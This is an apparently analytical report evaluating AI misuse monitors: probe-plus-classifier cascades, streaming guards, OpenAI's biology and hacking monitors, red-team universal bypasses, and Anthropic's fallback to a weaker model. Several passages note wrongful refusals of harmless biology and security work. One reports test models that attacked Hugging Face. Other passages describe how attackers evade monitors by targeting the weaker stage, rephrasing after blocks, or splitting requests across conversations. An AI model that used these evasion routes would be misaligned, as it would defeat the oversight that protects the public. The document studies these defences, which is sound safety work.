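Suppose that stage one escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of harmful ones. Of those it receives, stage two flags 1% of the harmless and 95% of the harmful. With 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, the numbers are:

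| | Total | Escalated by stage one | Flagged by stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 98 | about 93 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 500,000 | about 5,000 |

The combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, and recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The stage that uses more compute reads about 5% of the traffic. About one flag in 55 is correct, which is poor but nearly ten times the proportion for the single monitor with a 0.5% false positive rate in the earlier example.

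The average compute per exchange is the compute for stage one plus the escalated share times the compute for stage two. Cunningham and colleagues use illustrative figures of 0.1% of the guarded model's compute for a probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. If 5% of exchanges are escalated, the two-stage check uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on every exchange.

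The two harmful exchanges that stage one lets through never reach stage two, so even a perfect second classifier would leave recall at 98%. This matters more when someone attacks the system, because the attacker only needs to get past the weaker stage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small weakness in the first stage, barely visible on ordinary test data, could give an attacker a significant advantage.

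Multiplying the two rates also assumes that stage two's 1% is its error rate on harmless exchanges that the probe has already flagged, which are harder to classify than average. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of all traffic might wrongly flag a much larger share of escalated exchanges, so an operator has to measure the second rate on those. But the two stages may make different mistakes. In some of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the pair did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, probably because the probe had screened out harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

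### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic combined these ideas in the system it described in January 2026. Its 2025 design judged the prompt and the response separately, so it missed some attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. For example, an instruction to "heat the second ingredient slowly" is harmless in a reply about custard, but only the prompt shows what the reply is about. The new exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then checks the response alongside the prompt as the response is generated.

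The team tested four designs by paying people to attack them. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
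| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check with two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage check with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third design, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost because it read all traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that cost. The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For escalated exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two language models.

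*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with the exchange classifier, an intermediate design that needed 50% more computation than the old one. Compared with the old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computation for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system normally scores requests without acting on them. Anthropic presents it as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the old design, in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Better thresholds, newer training data or different traffic may explain much of the 87%. The evidence that probes cut computing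 costs is much stronger than the evidence that they cut false alarms. In the team's tests, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may again face more wrongful refusals than the average user.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. If people found vulnerabilities in the final system at the same rate as in the old design, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 of them. At that rate, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The team had also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests. Nobody found a universal bypass in the final test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the rewards programme did find universal bypasses for the third design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

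Anthropic says that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal representations. Cunningham and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later system, had earlier thought that probes might be relatively weak under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model the attacker is trying to influence. The result of the final test is some evidence against that worry, but the participants were attacking the probe and the classifier together, so it doesn't show how well a probe resists attack on its own.

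### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with hacking in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also covers hacking. The subject is difficult to monitor because harmful requests look much like ordinary security work and everyday programming, and programming makes up a lot of traffic.

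The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The short attacks in the team's data have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 and consist mostly of program code. A linear probe that averages over the prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, as expected, since a 100-token request is only a ten-thousandth of a million-token prompt. Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request, but then one extreme score among a million harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

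The obvious remedy is to train on long prompts. That works, but the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the memory of the team's chips, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still cope with long ones:

- An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token before averaging. The weights of a million irrelevant tokens can still add up and drown out the few that matter.
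- A MultiMax probe has several scoring heads. Each takes its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds the results.
- A rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest one. An isolated spike counts for less, and the length of the prompt can't dilute a harmful stretch.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
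|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The team chose the rolling-window probe for further work. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, tried about 2,500 designs in an automated search and independently found a form of MultiMax with an error of 2.53%.

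In the results table from Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower weighted errors than any of the probes, although the paper claims at one point that one probe outperforms all the language models tested. A fairer reading is that a probe came close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The chosen probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. That rate would be a nuisance if every flag triggered a block, but it is acceptable for a first stage that sends flagged prompts on for another check.

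Their two-stage check uses the probe's result when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports that the combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

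Attacks that unfold over a conversation or adapt to the defence remain a problem. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten to disguise them. Flash missed 14% and 21% respectively. Google has since used the findings to put probes into public versions of Gemini. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well these designs would stop a response that turns harmful halfway through.

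### Open guards for streaming responses

Developers who can't read a model's activations can run a separate guard that scores the text as it arrives. The weights of Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 are public, so anyone can run them. Each is a language model with a classification head that reads the guard's own hidden states instead of the monitored model's. The head uses the same formula as a probe and still scores every token in one pass, but running the second model takes extra compute.

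Qwen3Guard-Stream comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. To find where a training response turns harmful, the Qwen Team had several models continue it from each token. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text up to that token was unsafe. The team labeled the first token to pass both tests, and every token after it, as harmful. The second test matters because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

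When deployed, the guard flags a response only if it rates two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. On English responses, the 4-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 81.8, against 83.7 for a version of the same size that reads the complete response. Scoring text as it arrives therefore lowers F1 by about two points. Both averages are slightly inflated because the team counted "controversial" as either safe or unsafe on each benchmark, depending on which gave the better score.

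To measure delay, people marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses. In 86% of cases, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. Responses that included a model's reasoning were harder. The guard flagged about 67% of them within 128 tokens and the rest later or not at all.

HaloGuard 2.0, by Lenin and colleagues, has 0.8 billion parameters and learns from the same written constitution as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an earlier guard that checks only prompts. Their most useful finding is that the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had learned to judge the prompt and mostly ignore the answer, a failure that F1 scores don't show. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses they had written, each pair answering the same prompt, in which one response turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%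 and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The training data made this shortcut easy because nearly 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely needed to detect a change. Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 further responses, pairing safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. They trained a copy of the guard on these responses, then averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, compared with 81.0 for the best streaming version of Qwen3Guard under a fixed rule.

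That comparison favours HaloGuard because its makers built the extra training data from its mistakes on the same six benchmarks and also used them to choose its thresholds, although they removed near-copies of the test examples from the training data. Choosing the thresholds on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half lowered the score only to 83.3, but this doesn't correct for the training data. Across all six benchmarks, HaloGuard still missed 19.5% of harmful responses and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. The benchmarks contain many borderline cases, so it should flag a much smaller share of harmless responses in ordinary traffic.

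Averaging also undid part of the correction's gain. In an earlier round, the corrected copy alone scored 72.6% on a measure of catching harm that begins midway, while the averaged version scored 47.6%. The averaged version had the higher F1, 81.0 against 76.3, and the released guard was built the same way. A developer who mainly wants to stop answers early might reasonably prefer the corrected copy alone, despite its lower F1.

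On one high-end Nvidia chip, HaloGuard 2.0 takes about 24 milliseconds to score the next token in each of 64 responses at once. That is fast enough for models that write up to about 42 tokens per second. Even when it keeps up, some harmful text can reach the user before HaloGuard flags it, so Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text on the most dangerous subjects.

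## OpenAI's monitors for biology and hacking, from o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI also uses a two-stage check, but it started with only the slower stage, a reasoning model that began monitoring biology and chemistry conversations with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. By July 2025 it had put a fast classifier in front of this kind of monitor. It extended its safeguards to hacking in early 2026, and in July 2026 it added classifiers that read the model's activations. The GPT-6.2 card of November 2026 covers safeguards for both subjects. OpenAI has changed which monitor errors it reports and how it tests for them, so figures from different cards are hard to compare.

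OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how much protection a model needs. Under the framework, it tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model can reach one of two levels, High or Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards.

### The simulated test for o3

Neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High capability threshold, so OpenAI didn't have to write a formal report on their safeguards. But according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, several tests suggested that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, so the company deployed a monitor that could block responses.

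The card gives one figure for this monitor's accuracy, a recall of 98.7%. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, flagged 309 conversations as unsafe over about 1,000 hours of work. OpenAI then simulated its blocking rules on those conversations and found that the monitor would have blocked 305 of them.

Four misses are too few for a precise estimate. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 96.7% to 99.6%, so the true miss rate could be more than twice the reported 1.3%. A bigger problem is that the conversations were already over. In live use, someone whose request is blocked can reword it and try again, and OpenAI says that the simulation leaves this out. Suppose that each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would then be

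1 − 0.987⁵⁰ ≈ 48%

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a hopeless request will keep failing, but an attacker who learns from each block should succeed more often than an estimate based on independent attempts suggests. OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with such attackers, and 50 blocked attempts would give staff 50 chances to notice the person making them. The card doesn't report how often staff did notice.

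The test also can't measure false alarms. It contained only conversations that the red-teamers considered unsafe, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### Two tiers for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can use websites and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High for biology and chemistry, and its system card describes the safeguards in far more detail than the o3 card did.

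The design has two tiers. A fast topic classifier flags text about biology, and a reasoning model then checks the flagged text against a written policy to determine whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer across all of the product's traffic.

The policy has three main categories:

- Weaponisation is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as making an attack more effective.
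- High-risk dual use is any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use is general explanation that wouldn't by itself let anyone carry out an experiment.

The monitor should let general explanations through and block the rest. It would probably classify a baker's question about a dying sourdough starter as biology and pass it to the reasoning model, which would judge it harmless. It would block a vaccine researcher who asked for help growing a virus. The researcher would surely consider that a false positive, but OpenAI's tests wouldn't count it as one because the block is correct under the policy.

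OpenAI tested the two tiers separately:

| Tier | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text representative of live traffic, with synthetic labels |
| Reasoning model | Weaponisation or high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% | Difficult cases that biologists labelled by hand |

The topic classifier's precision is more informative than its recall, because OpenAI chose the threshold to give at least 95% recall. About a quarter of what the classifier passes on to the reasoning model isn't about biology, which wastes some computing but doesn't block anyone. If 200,000 of 10 million exchanges (2%) were about biology, the classifier would pass on about 192,000 of those 200,000 and 69,000 others, so the reasoning model would read only 2.6% of the traffic.

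The reasoning model's test was much harder. Some examples were bypasses that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and others lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The fall in recall from 98.7% in April to 83.8% in July is therefore not evidence that the monitor got worse. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, takes the July figure as a sign that the monitor is moderately robust, but warns that sophisticated users may have more success evading it.

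For every 100 examples it should have flagged, the reasoning model flagged 84, along with about 46 it should have let through. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible. Readers can't calculate the false positive rate without the number of acceptable examples in the test. The precision is also a poor guide to live use, because it was measured on a set full of harmful cases.

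The card gives no recall figure for the two tiers together. Multiplying their separate recalls gives 80%, but that may understate how much harmful content the whole system catches. The topic classifier's 96% recall applies to biology in general, and its recall on dangerous content could be higher, because instructions for growing a pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a dog's diet.

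The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, carried out the kind of persistent attack that the o3 simulation had left out. It began with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, and over four rounds of attacks and repairs it found seven universal bypasses that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. Unlike ordinary attackers, the testers could read the policy and the monitor's reasoning. Even so, the result shows that a recall of 98.7% on finished conversations is a poor guide to how well the monitor would hold up against a determined attacker.

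FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some of the defences but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI accepts that forbidden information might appear briefly in the agent's visible steps even when the monitor blocks the final answer. It considers such fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

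In August 2025, OpenAI applied the same two tiers to all traffic on the reasoning versions of GPT-5. The larger change was that the model now had safe-completion training. This probably made monitoring harder in one respect, because a model that gives a general answer where it would once have refused produces more text close to the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use, where OpenAI had looked for its difficult test cases.

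### Why hacking is harder

OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. A month later, it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. Those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work. A security engineer who finds a flaw in a program often has to prove it is dangerous by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Someone else could use the same exploit to break into any system whose owner hasn't fixed the flaw. Whether the work is legitimate may depend on who owns the target and whether they gave permission, which a monitor usually can't verify from the text.

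For the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, OpenAI separated permitted from prohibited security work largely by scale and autonomy. Users could study security, look for flaws in code themselves with the model's help, debug programs and automate a company's routine security work. The policy prohibited developing advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately, and having the model spend long periods attacking other people's live systems. For users outside the trusted-access programme, the monitors also blocked large-scale automated searches for flaws and attempts to develop exploits that combine several flaws. In biology, the monitors blocked help with tasks such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin.

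OpenAI defended this fairly permissive line by arguing that its models were still better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected systems, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. The company expected this advantage to shrink as models improved.

### What the GPT-5.6 figures show

OpenAI reported recall separately for the prompt and the response:

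| Subject | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Hacking | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The last column presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either the prompt or the response. If so, checking prompts as well as responses adds 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in hacking. If the two checks made independent mistakes, overall recall for hacking would be about 95%:

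1 − (0.251 × 0.202) ≈ 0.949

The actual figure is 14 points lower, so the two checks mostly miss the same cases. One likely reason is that when a hacking request looks like ordinary security work, the answer tends to look like it too.

Unlike the table for ChatGPT agent, this one covers the two tiers as a single system. That is an improvement, because the risk to the public depends on how much gets past both. But OpenAI no longer reports precision, so readers can't tell how many harmless cases the monitors flagged to reach these recalls.

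The omission matters more because OpenAI also says in the card that its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. If both generations faced the same activity, the earlier safeguards blocked at most about a tenth of it, since the new ones can't block more than all of it. Either the earlier safeguards missed nearly everything, or OpenAI now treats much more activity as potentially harmful. The second explanation seems likelier, since OpenAI calls the new approach conservative and warns that it can create friction for harmless users.

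To reduce that friction, OpenAI lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model. This is close to a fallback, except that the user decides whether to switch.

The card gives more detail about attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on an older type of Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal bypasses. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI made repairs, though the 0% applies only to this attack. The model itself did not resist the attack, so the fall from 83% to 10% is good evidence that the blocking system stopped most of it.

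In every round of testing before launch, UK AISI found universal bypasses for hacking requests, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. The testers again had inside information, including immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the bypasses they reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

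These findings are compatible with a recall of 80.6%. Recall on a fixed set of examples measures how often the monitors detect known kinds of misuse, but an attacker can keep searching for kinds they miss.

### The first model rated Critical

The next model forced OpenAI to revisit its case for broad access. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), by early August the company could no longer rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

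- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. The decision also followed a July incident, not involving Astra, in which, Fortune (2026) reported, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

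OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In the company's own tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also reports tests by the security company Irregular, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on targets with the strongest protections. The Critical rating therefore depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count. The stricter rating looks sensible given what Astra did to the browser and operating system.

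Astra kept the misuse monitors from GPT-5.6, including the activation classifiers. The written limits on ordinary users also stayed much the same. Only users with trusted access may search for flaws on a large scale or develop combined exploits.

The biggest reported gains came from the model's own training. OpenAI tested the models, without their monitors, on fixed sets of attacks:

| Subject of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
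|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI had designed these attacks to defeat earlier models, so the low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerate its weakness on normal traffic. The scores still show how much the product could depend on its monitors, since the model alone stopped about one in 17 of the biology attacks. Half of the attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

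OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter policy that the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most hacking requests that could serve either attack or defence, and the monitors read more context. These measures address attacks that a user splits into steps the policy allows and spreads over several conversations or accounts. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time can miss such an attack because each step is allowed on its own.

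The Astra card, like the GPT-5.6 card, includes a table of the combined monitors' performance on difficult cases. Both contain the same sentence about the reasoning monitor, which OpenAI found to perform comparably to GPT-5.5. Progress since then therefore seems to have come mostly from other parts of the system, such as the activation classifiers and the models' training.

Four private companies attacked the guarded version of Astra and found no bypass severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new bypasses that got the model to help with exploits, and says it addressed them. The safeguards chapter has no section on attacks by UK AISI, whose findings were the most worrying in the GPT-5.6 card. The private companies' results are encouraging, but their tests weren't a direct follow-up to UK AISI's findings.

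Later in September, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. It rated both High for hacking and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. On recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, GPT-6 Sol built working exploits at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Astra, so the difference in their ratings reflected a large difference in ability.

### What Daybreak unlocks

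Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving defenders more of its models' hacking abilities. Its trusted-access part is called Trusted Access for Cyber, and an approved user gets a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue. The Astra card reports how often the models complete security tasks with and without it:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
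|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For finding, analysing and fixing flaws, both models reached 100% with Daybreak Blue.

An ordinary user who asks Astra to build an exploit will therefore nearly always fail, however innocent the reason. The policy itself excludes the work unless OpenAI knows who is asking, so these failures aren't false positives in the sense of the monitor misapplying its policy. If OpenAI published a low false positive rate for the monitors, it wouldn't count these users or the vaccine researcher.

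Daybreak Blue doesn't remove the monitors, and some requests remain blocked for everyone. On a separate test of advanced and often unrestricted hacking requests, Astra fully completed 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue on. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the extra access stays within its intended purpose. The completion rates measure the model and the monitors together, so they don't show whether the model or the monitors stopped the other requests.

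Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by verifying their identity. Individuals must also turn on extra account security or they go back to standard access. This matters because the setting raises the success rate for exploits from 2.4% to 92% in the table, so a stolen account with Daybreak Blue would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI therefore relies less on recognising dangerous requests and more on verifying users and protecting their logins, but the card has no figures for how reliably it does those last two things.

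OpenAI opened access to Astra in stages. It said before the launch that a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced security work first, and that Daybreak Blue would follow. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including interruptions to work that appeared unrelated to security.

OpenAI's programme for biology, Trusted Access for Biology Research, is for organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use before allowing higher-risk answers that could be used for either research or harm. A scientist at an approved institute can get help that is blocked for everyone else, but the programme has no identity check for individuals like the one security researchers can use to apply to Daybreak. As in hacking, OpenAI continues to monitor use and block the most dangerous categories.

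### More figures, but few on false alarms

OpenAI published far more numbers about its safeguards in 2026 than in April 2025, when it gave a single recall figure. Most of the new numbers concern attacks, the model's own refusals, or what approved users can do. The ChatGPT agent card, which gave precision for each tier, was more informative about how often the monitors stop legitimate requests than the GPT-5.6 card was a year later.

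An outside test in the Astra card partly fills this gap for biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent the guarded models a mixture of requests that it thought they should refuse and requests that it considered harmless:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

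With Astra, the share of dangerous requests that got through fell by half, while the share of harmless requests refused rose nearly fivefold. SecureBio counted both blocks and replies that avoided the question, so these figures measure the whole product. Some of the increase in wrongful refusals probably came from the model, because refusals of harmless biology requests also rose in OpenAI's own test of the models without monitors, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

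A rate of 4.7% means about one harmless request in 21 failed. The test was about biology, so the rate doesn't imply that ordinary users are refused that often, but it is a significant burden for people who work in the field. Whether that burden is justified depends on how dangerous the extra blocked answers would have been. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model does give can differ greatly in risk.

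SecureBio's result for GPT-5.6 Sol also looks very different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's monitors had a recall of 94.8% on the company's own biology test, but the complete product, including the model's refusals, turned down only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. The two tests used different examples and different standards for what a model should withhold. A general answer that OpenAI considers safe could count as a failure in SecureBio's test, so the lower figure doesn't show that the higher one is wrong. But treating 94.8% as the share of dangerous biology requests that OpenAI stops means accepting OpenAI's judgment of which requests are dangerous.

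## Claude Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex decide whether to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic made that switch automatic in its own apps with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. When one of Fable's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. Anthropic accepted many false positives because a wrong flag does less harm when another model still answers. At first, it sent most biology questions to Opus.

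### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. In June, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. It gave the same partners Mythos 5, which had the hacking safeguards removed, and released Fable 5 to everyone with extra classifiers around it. Both have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, so a Fable 5 user who never triggers a classifier gets essentially the same performance as Mythos 5.

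Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair lists four subjects that the new classifiers cover: hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), and the development of frontier AI models. The older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons stayed in place.

Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than the older Opus 4.8. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The evidence in biology was less direct. Six teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, and two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result explains the worry that the model could stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's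 threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic chose to launch Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that it knew would catch many harmless requests, and to narrow them later. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

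### Who answers, who is told and who pays

The outcome of a flag depends on how the user reaches the model. At launch, the arrangements were:

| Where | What happened by default | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus 4.8 answered | The user, through a notice naming the model |
| API | The request failed | The developer, through a reason code |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Opus 4.8 took over | Anyone who checked the session log |

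A developer using the API can write code to retry the request on another model, or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. The developer then decides whether to tell their own customers about the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate event in its log, not in the text of the answer.

Claude Code now follows the same rules as the other apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5 and its two successors. After a switch, the user sees a notice, and the answer carries a label with the model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one flag can affect many answers. Switching back may not help for long, because the request that caused the flag is still in the conversation and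 can cause another flag. The classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier chats, so a web page the user has never read can trigger a switch.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can either reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. No fallback is available for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

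What Anthropic charges for a blocked request depends on its subject and when the block comes. If the hacking classifiers block a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic doesn't charge for it. It does charge for early blocks on biology, distillation and frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already sent. The customer also pays Opus's price for its answer, less a credit for having to process the conversation again.

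At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, an early block on a 100,000-token prompt about biology would presumably cost $0.80, before the charge for Opus's answer. An attacker who tries thousands of variations would notice that cost, as would a laboratory that feeds the model long papers. Anthropic defends the charge by saying that false positives were rarest in the subjects it charges for, as of September 2026, but the help page gives no false-positive rates.

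### Twenty-seven turns into an exploit

The hacking safeguard is a probe followed by a trained classifier, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden hacking, variations that imitate likely bypasses, and attacks written by an automated attacker. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these allow abuse on a large scale.

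The most informative test of this system used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build an exploit. The benchmark has 16 milestones, ranging from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any program the attacker chooses. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8.

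Anthropic gave the model ten attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. In each turn, the model reads the latest results and takes its next step. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

That is a recall of 99.3%, but the attempts were easy to detect because every one was an undisguised effort to build an exploit. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the three unflagged attempts succeeded.

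The delay matters more because, in 27 turns, a capable model could read the patch, work out what was wrong with the old code, set up the software and write an input that makes it crash. A maintainer checking the patch would do much the same, which is probably why the system doesn't flag the work sooner. Turning the crash into control of the machine is usually harder and comes later. Anthropic found that the classifiers prevented any progress in hacking tests with Fable set to block instead of falling back. If that was also true on ExploitBench, the turns before the flag were mostly preparation.

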